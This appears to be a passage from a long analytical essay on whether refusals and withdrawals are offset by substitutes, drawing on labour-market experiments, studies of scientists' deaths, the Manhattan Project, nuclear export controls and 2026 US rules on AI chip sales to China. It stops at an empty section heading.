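Schneider and colleagues also cite Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021), a different Krueger from the one who studied tyres. That study found that firms and sectors with better environmental ratings pay lower wages, even within the same occupation and after controlling for many worker characteristics. The gap could arise because people accept less to work for a clean firm or demand more to work for a dirty one. Either way, the dirty firm has to pay more for similar labour.

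Schneider and colleagues used a laboratory market to separate a job's morality from its other features. Groups of six participants stated the wages they would accept, and computerised employers hired the cheapest. The job was to recommend one of ten options to a stranger, honestly in the neutral version and dishonestly in the immoral one. The lie was likely to cost the stranger money and UNICEF the price of a malaria treatment. Both versions took the same effort, but wages were higher for lying and stayed higher as participants gained experience.

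Refusals therefore raise wages, which gives employers a reason to hire fewer people. If refusals explain the whole 9.1% premium, and each 1% rise in pay reduces the number of jobs by 0.5%, an industry one standard deviation worse in public opinion would employ about 4.5% fewer people than if nobody objected to the work. This effect is easy to overlook because most of the people who cause it never applied for a job there.

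### Who accepts the job instead

The premium attracts people who mind the work least. Before the laboratory market opened, participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another player and UNICEF. Those who were more willing to lie later got more of the immoral jobs, but no more of the neutral ones. In a separate survey, the same kind of people said they were more willing to work for firms and industries that others considered immoral. These findings suggest that the unscrupulous rival in Bernard Williams's thought experiment about George is a realistic guess at who would replace him.

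Schneider and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which the number of people hired was fixed, so the substitution claim was true by design: anyone who refused the job passed it to somebody else. Whoever got the job could also give up some of the pay to reduce the harm. Participants who cared only about consequences should therefore have competed for the harmful job as eagerly as for a beneficial one. The more scrupulous participants still held back, much as Williams thought George was entitled to do.

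Contrary to expectation, people who accepted the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than people in the beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues tentatively offer several explanations, including that higher wages made generosity more affordable and that participants were making up for having taken the job. This finding is a reason to doubt that a less scrupulous successor always does more damage. But every worker in the experiment had a simple way to limit the harm and nobody could overrule them, whereas an employee who wants to make a cigarette less addictive needs the company's permission.

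### How career advisers changed their minds

In its early years, 80,000 Hours emphasized replaceability, the idea that when someone turns down a job, the next candidate usually takes it. On this view, a person's impact in a job is only how much better or worse they do it than that candidate would have. William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the charity, used similar reasoning in 2014 to defend high-paying careers, even morally controversial ones, for people who would give away much of their salary. He argued that if they refused the job, the employer would hire someone else and still do most of the same harm, and the replacement probably wouldn't make the donations.

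This argument also made ordinary charity work look less valuable, since a charity that loses one good applicant can hire another. In 2015, 80,000 Hours told its readers that replaceability mattered less than it had suggested. One problem was that the early argument treated the number of jobs as fixed, which 80,000 Hours' own supply-and-demand estimate contradicts. Another was that the best candidate can be much better than the next, especially in skilled work. 80,000 Hours now advises against seriously harmful jobs in almost all cases, even if the overall benefits seem greater than the harm, partly for moral reasons that do not depend on replacement.

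The early argument also left out what happens after the first replacement, who usually leaves another job. Suppose an engineer turns down a post at a missile manufacturer, which hires someone from a car company instead. The car company recruits from a wind turbine maker, which can't find anyone. The missile manufacturer is unaffected, but fewer wind turbines are built. If the engineer who refused then takes the turbine job, all three employers are fully staffed and the refusal has changed only who works where.

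Such chains of vacancies must be common, since more than half of all vacancies in Germany exist because somebody quit, according to research that Jäger and colleagues cite. They also looked for chains inside firms, where a death might let a line of colleagues move up a rank, and found a small rise in promotions. Among colleagues in the same occupation, those who had earned less than the dead worker gained €290 in the first year, while those who had earned more gained €104, which could be due to chance. But the average pay of the occupations people moved into rose far less than their own pay did, so promotions probably account for only a minority of the raises.

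A worker's refusal affects the contested industry only if the chain of replacements ends there. If the skill is useful in many industries, as accounting is, the job left unfilled will probably be in a harmless one. If almost everyone with the skill works in the contested industry, as nuclear warhead designers do, each replacement comes from a similar employer, and the last employer in the chain has to train a beginner or leave the job unfilled.

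### One engineer, then a tenth of the specialty

The substitution-rate formula estimates how often each of these two outcomes occurs. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who design missile guidance systems, each earning €60,000 a year, and no other industry uses their skill. Over several years, a 1% rise in pay draws 1% more people into the specialty, mostly graduates and engineers from neighbouring fields (Es = 1). The same rise makes employers cut 0.5% of posts (Ed = 0.5). The substitution rate is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

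If one engineer leaves for good, pay in the specialty rises by about 0.07%, or €40 a year, which is too little for anyone to notice. Her employer probably hires a replacement from a competitor within months. But on average, for every three engineers who leave, two new people enter the specialty and one post disappears, perhaps at a company where none of the three worked.

Now suppose 100 engineers leave. This withdrawal is too large for the simple formula, so the calculation has to find the wage at which supply and demand are equal again. Let w be the new wage divided by the old one. The remaining engineers and the newcomers together number 900 × w, and employers want 1,000 / √w. These are equal when w is about 1.073, so pay rises by 7.3% and the specialty has about 965 engineers. Newcomers have replaced about 65 of the 100 who left. Employers pay 3.6% more in total wages for about 3.5% less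 work.

Replacement is much weaker at first if training takes years. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 in the first year and the same elasticity of demand, the results are:

| Who leaves | Horizon | Rise in pay | Engineers replaced | Engineers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | First year | 0.17% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 of 1,000 | Several years | 0.07% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 of 1,000 | First year | 19% | 16 | 84 |
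| 100 of 1,000 | Several years | 7.3% | 65 | 35 |

The rate is nearly the same whether one engineer leaves or a hundred, so on these assumptions even a single resignation would make a difference.

A mass resignation could have effects that fixed elasticities leave out. Employers would hire the most suitable recruits first, and later ones would need more pay or more training. Jäger and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's hiring rate raises the cost of recruiting one more person by only about 4%. However, they studied small firms that each lost one worker while neighbouring firms carried on as usual, so their estimate cannot be used to predict what happens when every employer in a specialty is short of the same people. A project that needs twelve specialists may also stop altogether when it has only nine.

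A public departure may prompt colleagues who had doubts to follow, which would lower the substitution rate, or the 7.3% raise may persuade them to stay. Departures also change the make-up of the workforce. Suppose that 300 of the original 1,000 engineers would have refused to conceal a safety fault, that all 100 who left were among them, and that none of the 65 newcomers would refuse. The amount of work falls by only 3.5%, but the share of engineers who would refuse falls from 30% to 21%.

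## Whether discoveries wait for particular people or teams

A company that loses an engineer needs someone to do the same work next year, but a discovery has to happen only once, so if a scientist drops out, the effect to measure is how long that delays the discovery.

### How often a rival is close behind

The case for full substitution rests on the many discoveries that several people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The American sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 such cases, according to lecture notes by the economist Carolyn Stein. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961), he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, discoveries made by only one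 person are the exceptions that need explaining.

One of Merton's examples is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. His silence had the same effect as a withdrawal. Other people later made the same discoveries independently, but the wait varied a great deal. Cavendish established how electric force weakens with distance in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law about 12 years later, in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current, which Georg Ohm did not publish until 46 years later, in 1827.

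Modern records allow a more systematic count. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists upload each finished structure to a shared database at about the time they submit their paper, and the entry stays hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. A second team that uploads a structure of the same protein before the first team's entry becomes public must have finished the work independently.

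Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. They involved about 5% of all projects, and few had more than two teams. In one, a group at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a group at Leiden University uploaded an almost identical one a week later. The Irvine structure became public in June and the Leiden one in August, so without the Irvine group, the structure would have become public two months later.

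The other 95% of projects had no rival that close, but someone else might still have done them. Hill and Stein left out near ties and very complex proteins, and didn't count rivals who had started experiments but not finished them. Many of the projects were also follow-up work on proteins whose structure somebody had already published.

Scientists compete most over the most promising problems. Papers from the races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other projects, so substitution is probably fastest for the discoveries that other scientists would miss most. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, found that competition also makes teams hurry. Scientists working on the most contested proteins uploaded their results two months sooner than those working on less sought-after ones, and their work was worse, as Kellogg Insight (2025) reports. The pattern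 was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on being first, according to Stein (2021). If one team publicly left such a race, the others might therefore slow down and do better work. The race formula omits this slowdown, which would lengthen the delay.

Scientists also overestimate the risk that a rival will publish first. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The average answer was 27%, while the rate estimated from the database is about 3%. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who had been beaten to publication may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a researcher's sincere belief that someone else is about to make the same discovery.

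### Discoveries with no second discoverer

Merton's list cannot show how common multiple discovery is, because it contains only cases in which at least two people succeeded. The 264 cases might be most of the important discoveries in their fields or a tiny fraction of them.

Historians can also undercount the people who were close to a discovery, because a scientist who reads that someone else has solved a problem may abandon it. Hill and Stein could partly correct for this because their database includes structures that never appeared in a journal. Losing a race at the last moment rarely made a team give up, since 85% of the losers still published, compared with 88% of the winners.

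Teams that were beaten earlier had more opportunity to change their projects. Those that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure took 1.4 years longer to upload one than teams beaten at the last moment. They tended to add further structures and to write more about what the protein does. A later reader might see original contributions in their papers and not realise that these teams had nearly made the first discovery too.

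Counting how many people made a discovery therefore cannot settle how replaceable they are. A better test is what happens to a field or team when it suddenly loses someone.

### When a scientist or inventor dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It follows 5,267 of their coauthors on medical school faculties and matches nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthor had not died.

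The coauthors' output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The smaller figure excludes papers written with the star. Each star had about 47 coauthors, so a 5% fall for each equals the entire output of more than two coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost work. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because colleagues were still working on the star's last ideas.

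Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Those whose star had recently sat on a panel that awards grants did no worse than the rest, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas more than his or her influence. Close collaborators found other coauthors, but this made up for only part of their loss.

These results may overstate how hard eminent scientists are to replace, because coauthors are the people most likely to suffer from a death, and people who never worked with the star may fill the gap. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) therefore looked at whole subfields. It compared 3,076 small subfields affected by 452 deaths, both sudden and expected, with 31,142 subfields in which a similar star was still alive. It left the stars' own papers out of the count.

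| Who wrote the papers | Change in papers published after the death |
|---|---|
| The star's former coauthors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2% (could be due to chance) |

The coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, so a modest rise in everyone else's output was enough to outweigh the decline in theirs. Other researchers had fully made up for that decline within five years. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. It is less certain that the newcomers also replaced the papers the star would have written, because those papers are not in the count. The newcomers would have written just about enough papers to replace a star who wrote 5% of a subfield's papers, but not one who wrote 15%.

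The new papers, however, came mainly from people outside the subfield, who drew on other literature, and were especially likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep outsiders out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They were slower to enter subfields where the star's allies formed a tight group or controlled funding and publication.

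Losing a star therefore had little lasting effect on the pace of these subfields but changed their direction. The substitution rate measured in papers may be close to 1 even if some discoveries the star would have made arrive much later or not at all. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their result to fields such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the research. Newcomers can set up a small biology laboratory far more easily than they can build a particle accelerator.

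Inventors are hard to replace within their own teams as well. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor died early. An earlier version of the paper reported a sample of 4,714 deaths. Eight years later, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have. The declines were concentrated in close-knit teams, whose members had become more productive together the longer they collaborated. Disruption at the employer did not explain the declines.

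If so, a team that leaves together should keep much of its ability. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found evidence of this among American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on their team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but those who moved to a new firm with their colleagues became more productive. Ten people who resign separately may therefore take less useful capacity with them than ten who leave together to start a rival. Both studies measure what happens to the inventors, and neither shows whether other firms developed the missing inventions.

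### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that it used to expel Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Some science departments lost many of their researchers and others none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and missed others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these two events to compare the effects of losing researchers with those of losing buildings.

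| What a department lost | Fall in its research output | Did the fall persist? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of its buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Neither fall is enormous, since a standard deviation measures how widely output varied. But losing scientists did four times as much damage at first as losing buildings, and the damage lasted much longer. Dismissing leading scientists was worse still, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other good researchers. Laboratories now rely more on expensive equipment, so the comparison with buildings might be different today.

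German universities did not find equally good replacements for the scientists they lost. But science lost less than the departments did, because many of those who escaped continued their research abroad, partly for the benefit of Germany's enemies. Hans Bethe, for example, lost his post in Tübingen in 1933 and ten years later was leading the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

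### When a government stops paying

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private money, but they had to raise it and often set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources it took.

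*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American research output was 35 to 40% lower than it would have been without the restriction. ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank, cites this finding to argue that private money does not make up for cuts in public research funding. However, the shortfall was concentrated in the first two years, and American research recovered after 2003, so the result again depends on the length of time considered.

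Researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners drove the recovery. They were presumably better able to find private money or use cell lines created abroad. State governments also provided money, including $3 billion for stem-cell research that Californian voters approved in 2004. The field regained much of its output, but a larger share of the work came from institutions that could do without federal support.

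The 35 to 40% is a fall in American output, and some of the missing work may have been done in Britain, Israel or Singapore, so none of this gives a substitution rate for the world. Scientists also found an alternative to using embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. The following year his group and James Thomson's in Wisconsin announced on the same day that they had done this with human cells. Opponents of embryo research could regard this as a success, since the replacement avoided what they objected to.

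### The race to build the atomic bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, went to Los Alamos in 1944 believing that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using his own.

He was there because he thought Germany would get the bomb even if the Allies held back. This form of the substitution claim turned out to be false. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, and their physicists continued with a small reactor project. The Allies did not know how little progress Germany had made until late 1944, when American investigators found German papers in newly liberated Strasbourg.

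Rotblat had already begun to doubt that he should be at Los Alamos, but he kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut, he recalls in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He resigned when he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. According to Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

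His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States tested less than seven months later. By then more than 100,000 people were working on the project, and the main scientific problems were close to being solved. His departure also had little chance of persuading others. The authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him. One silent resignation so late in a project is about the least effective kind of withdrawal, so it tells us little about what would have happened if many physicists had refused in 1942, or had left together when they heard the news about Germany.

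The Soviet Union was the rival that did build a bomb, and it had help from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs gave Soviet agents detailed designs for the plutonium bomb, according to *Atomic Espionage*. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues where such information came from, so he suggested promising ideas at seminars and they worked them out for themselves, according to a summary of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

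The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much sooner than expected, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These figures are plausible because the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one, and Soviet physicists tested a better design of their own in 1951. By then, however, they had also learned from building the copy.

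The American bomb project helped the Soviet one in other ways besides espionage. Until the summer of 1945, Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but saw no need to hurry. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, was suspicious of what his spies told him. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and gave Stalin a reason to want one, and within weeks he had ordered a crash programme. American secrecy had also provided a clue in 1942, when the young physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flerov took this as a sign that they were working on a weapon.

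The copying then pushed the Americans to go faster. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos and passed on some early ideas about it. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession in January 1950, President Truman ordered work on that weapon to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order, but says it definitely influenced a second order. By then each side was speeding up the other, so neither country's programme shows what would have happened without the other's.

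### Delaying later nuclear programmes

Countries that wanted a nuclear bomb after 1949 knew that one could be built, and much of the physics was public. But many of them lacked the equipment to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. From the 1970s, the United States and other suppliers increasingly refused to sell it, which would have achieved little if knowledge had been all these countries needed.

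*Frustration and Delay* (2019), by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, examines the secondary effects of such controls. A government that cannot buy an enrichment plant openly may still build one or buy the parts in secret, but both take longer and fail more often. The effect of the delay depends on what the government does in those years. In *Nuclear Decisions*, Koch treats a weapons programme as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, which leaders make as money, technology and threats change. A programme that takes 20 years instead of 10 gives leaders many more chances to turn back.

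Her book covers nine countries in three periods, and their histories fit this account:

| Period | Built a bomb | Gave up first |
|---|---|---|
| Few outside restrictions | Soviet Union, France, Israel | None |
| Transition | India | Sweden, South Korea |
| Strong controls | Pakistan, South Africa | Brazil |

South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Nine selected cases cannot prove that the controls caused the outcomes, and countries also faced other pressures. South Korea, for example, depended on American troops for its defence. But the three countries that gave up show that a delay can become permanent if the people who wanted the project lose power or change their minds.

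R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy researcher, is much more sceptical of supply controls. He argues that policymakers rely too heavily on them, and that it is "misguided" to think that most countries can build a bomb only if they can import the technology, as Nextgov reported in *Expert* (2014). If he is right, a determined country with modest industry can replace what suppliers refuse to sell, so supply controls could postpone a bomb but would be a weak way to prevent one.

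Judging the controls by the countries that defied them also repeats the problem with Merton's list. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has worked since the late 1970s, but mostly on countries that never started a programme. Those that went ahead had the least to lose, so sanctions seemed to fail whenever the United States imposed them.

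A single evasion can defeat a long refusal to sell. Western countries restricted sales of advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union, but companies evaded the rules and, for $17 million, sold it nine machines for making submarine propellers. Afterwards American forces could detect Soviet submarines only from about 5 miles away, down from 100, and the US Department of Defense put the cost of making up for this at $30 billion, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026). This comparison attributes to the machines any improvements that Soviet engineers were making anyway. Still, it suggests that a follower may lack only one thing and may advance quickly once it gets it. For AI, RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* predicts that export controls and limits on access will delay others only for a limited time.

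### What a rival's lag says about delay

The delays in these cases range from two months for a protein structure to 46 years for Ohm's law. They were short where another team was already working on the same problem with the same methods, and long where nobody else had yet taken it up. The gap between the leader and the next competitor is a good measure of the delay for Irvine and Leiden because they worked in secret from each other. It would understate the delay if the competitor were close only because it had been copying the leader.

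Suppose a project has ten steps. The leader completes one a year and finishes in year 10. A follower starts a year later, stays a year behind throughout and finishes in year 11. If the follower works independently, it will finish in year 11 whatever the leader does. But suppose that it has been copying, and would need two years for each step on its own:

| When the leader stops | Independent follower finishes | Copying follower finishes |
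|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 11 | Year 11 |
| After step 9 | Year 11 | Year 12 |
| After step 6 | Year 11 | Year 15 |
| Before step 1 | Year 11 | Year 21 |

The two followers look the same as long as the leader keeps going. If the leader stops after step 6, the result arrives one year late with the first follower and five years late with the second. The difference matters more the earlier the leader stops, because there is less to copy.

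The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If spying saved it one to two years, then without an American project it would have finished at least five or six years after 1945. It would probably have taken longer still, because it would also have lacked the urgency and the proof that a bomb could work, both of which Hiroshima provided. Another country might have been faster, though Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. Its scientists had seen the design, but it lacked the factories and a government willing to pay for them in a hurry.

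Copying also explains why a leader can be hard to replace even when its results are easy to reproduce. In Hill and Stein's data, teams that lost a race before finishing their own work were more likely than teams that lost later to use the winner's published structure as a starting point, which made their work easier. Steps that a follower completed first or by a different method therefore help show how long a discovery would be delayed without the leader. A competitor with several such steps could probably carry on alone, but one whose every advance came a few months after the leader's might slow down sharply.

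## Judging whether substitution will be full, partial or absent

A firm can seem easier to replace than it is when it has many competitors or when the follower lag is short. The questions below help predict how much of a withdrawal others will make up. They start with whether rivals can physically produce more, because their eagerness makes no difference if they can't.

1. Do others have spare capacity? A rival with idle machines or staff can step in within weeks, while one at its limit first has to build or train. The US government lost in court over its Wyoming coal leases because it had no evidence that other mines could make up the shortfall.
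2. Is the product standard or specialised? Any maker of a standard product is a possible replacement. Rifles are easy to replace for this reason, and advanced fighters are not.
3. How many suppliers are there, and do they coordinate? When there are few, they leave more of the gap unfilled, and it takes only a few refusals to cut a buyer off. American states found this when the makers of execution drugs stopped supplying them.
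4. What does switching cost the buyer? If it costs a lot, the buyer may wait, go without or accept the supplier's conditions. Turkey, with its large fleet of F-16s, waited for more of them instead of buying Russian fighters.
5. Is an input scarce, or tied to the one who leaves? If so, a rival may be unable to replace the leaver even with plenty of money. German science departments recovered from the bombing of their buildings but not from the dismissal of their scientists.
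6. Does the replacement depend on copying the leaver? A rival that does will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. The Soviet bomb project, for example, relied partly on Klaus Fuchs's information.
7. Do others follow the example? Each one that does leaves fewer potential replacements. Joseph Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos had little chance of prompting others.

### When suppliers coordinate

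Coordination among suppliers can raise or lower the substitution rate. In the earlier example of a market with few sellers, five competing firms sold 50 tonnes. If they ran a cartel instead, they would sell only 30 tonnes, the amount that earns them the most profit as a group. That amount does not depend on how many members the cartel has, so if one stopped producing, the other four would share out its sales and the total would not change. The worst case for buyers is a departure that turns the remaining competitors into a cartel:

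| Behaviour of the firms | Total sales before | Total sales after one of five leaves | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete throughout | 50 tonnes | 48 tonnes | 0.8 |
| They run a cartel throughout | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 1 |
| They compete at first and form a cartel afterwards | 50 tonnes | 30 tonnes | −1 |

In the last row, the four remaining firms cut their sales from 40 tonnes to 30, so total sales fall by twice the amount the departing firm sold.

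Suppliers can also agree to refuse a particular customer, as governments do in an embargo. These agreements break down easily, because each refusal makes it more profitable for someone else to sell. They last longer if there are few members and each can easily see what the others are selling.

A count of suppliers should also cover every stage of production. Ten companies may sell a medicine whose active ingredient comes from a single factory. If one of the ten withdraws, the others can replace it, but if the factory's owner withdraws, none of them can. The United States had the same kind of control over the sale of South Korea's T-50 jet because the jet contained American technology.

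### Reading the answers together

| Signs of full substitution | Signs of partial substitution | Signs of absent substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals have idle capacity | Rivals can expand, but only at a higher cost | Rivals are at their limit |
| The product is the same whoever makes it | Rivals' versions do part of the job | Only the leaver makes a usable version |
| There are many independent suppliers, or one that fills every gap to hold the price steady | A few suppliers compete | The few other suppliers also refuse |
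| The buyer can switch in days at little cost | Switching takes months or years | Switching would make the buyer's existing equipment useless |
| Inputs are easy to buy | Inputs are scarce, but substitutes exist | The leaver controls an input that nobody else can make |
| Rivals have reached the same point by their own methods | Rivals have copied some steps and worked out others | Rivals advance only by copying the leaver |
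| Nobody else stops | A few others stop | Most others stop, or the law forbids replacement |

A rival needs capacity, inputs and a willing buyer all at once, so counting the signs in each column would be a mistake. If other factories have room to make 80% of the missing goods but can find materials for only 30%, the substitution rate cannot exceed 0.3, however many other signs point to full substitution.

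Over weeks, spare capacity and the cost of switching matter most, because there is no time to build factories. Over years, rivals can build factories and train people, so the main limits are scarce inputs and dependence on copying. Over decades, someone can usually make or design around a scarce input if the buyer wants the product badly enough, so substitution depends mainly on whether the buyer still wants the product and whether other suppliers have joined the refusal. Turkey built its own arms industry after the American embargo, while Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

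Substitution is hardest to judge when a condition has opposite effects over different periods. A scarce input makes a firm that withdraws hard to replace at first, but it also rewards whoever develops a substitute. Suppose it would cost $10 billion to develop a substitute for a scarce component. While the original supplier is still selling, a newcomer could earn only $1 billion a year and would take ten years to recover its money. Once the supplier has left, the newcomer could earn $4 billion a year and recover its money in two and a half years.

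The early gain may still outweigh the later loss. Suppose the supplier used to sell 100 components a year. After it withdraws, others replace only 10 of them in each of the first four years, which leaves buyers with 360 fewer. From the fifth year the newcomer sells 130 a year, 30 more than the old supplier would have. These extra sales take twelve years to make up the early shortage. Whether the withdrawal was worthwhile depends on what buyers would have done with the missing components in the first four years, and on how much harm the extra ones do later.

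Governments make substitution even harder to predict. In the market formulas, rivals expand because a higher price makes expansion profitable, but a government can fund a domestic industry that loses money for years. It may also decide to do so before any supplier withdraws, and then the new industry is not a response to the withdrawal.

### Nvidia's argument about China

All these difficulties arise in the dispute over selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American market leader in these chips, has long opposed US limits on these sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in June 2025 that if American firms stayed out of China, Huawei had the country covered, and everybody else too. Huawei is the Chinese electronics company that designs the best-known domestic alternative. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to a Senate committee on 3 December, he argued more broadly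 that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

He predicts that Huawei will make up for what American firms do not sell in China, which would be full substitution. He also predicts that Huawei will use the income and experience to win customers elsewhere, which could push the rate above 1. Supporters of the limits reply that Huawei cannot make enough good chips, so refusing to sell slows Chinese AI developers down.

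Testing the first prediction requires treating the United States as the withdrawing actor, not just Nvidia, because Nvidia's American rival AMD makes similar chips. The relevant outcome is the total computing power available to Chinese developers, including what they rent abroad.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It has since relaxed the rules for older chips and tightened them for Chinese companies operating abroad.

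In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, stopped refusing licences by default for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. It now judges each application separately under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and have a third party test the chips there, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The US government also takes 25% of the proceeds. The relaxation did not cover Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell chips.

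Another rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, based on the figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

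The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for factories to produce advanced chips for designers from restricted countries. Huawei had obtained large numbers of chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another Chinese firm.

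Nvidia has stopped shipping even the chips it had licences to sell to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in its latest quarter. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter.

The Chinese government had been limiting these purchases too. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first H200s went to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under China's own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company is thought to have American permission to buy up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise,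 a researcher at Georgetown University, says in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

This weakens both sides' arguments. If Beijing limits imports anyway, looser American rules would not keep China dependent on Nvidia for long. And China itself turned away some of the missing H200s, so the American rules are only part of the cause of any shortage.

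### How much Huawei can replace

The most useful public estimates of Huawei's output date from 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Kessler was defending the export controls he enforces, and Huawei's figure is a plan, not a count of deliveries, but even the planned output is small compared with Nvidia's sales.

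The 910C has about four fifths of the H200's processing speed and can move data in and out of memory two thirds as fast. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity. By processing speed alone, 600,000 of Huawei's chips would equal about 480,000 H200s.

The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. If a Blackwell chip costs about $50,000, including its share of the server and network, that is 0.9–1.2 million chips. Each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so together they would equal 2.0–2.9 million H200s. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, doubled its output in 2027 and did so only because of the rule, the extra chips would replace 17–24% of the lost computing power. Huawei's true share is probably lower because it was already expanding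 with Beijing's support. These estimates are rough because they depend on the assumed price and a bank's forecast.

James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. This is poor evidence of full substitution, because domestic suppliers can dominate a market that gets few imports. Chinese developers might still have far less computing power than they would with free access to Nvidia.

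### Smuggled and rented chips

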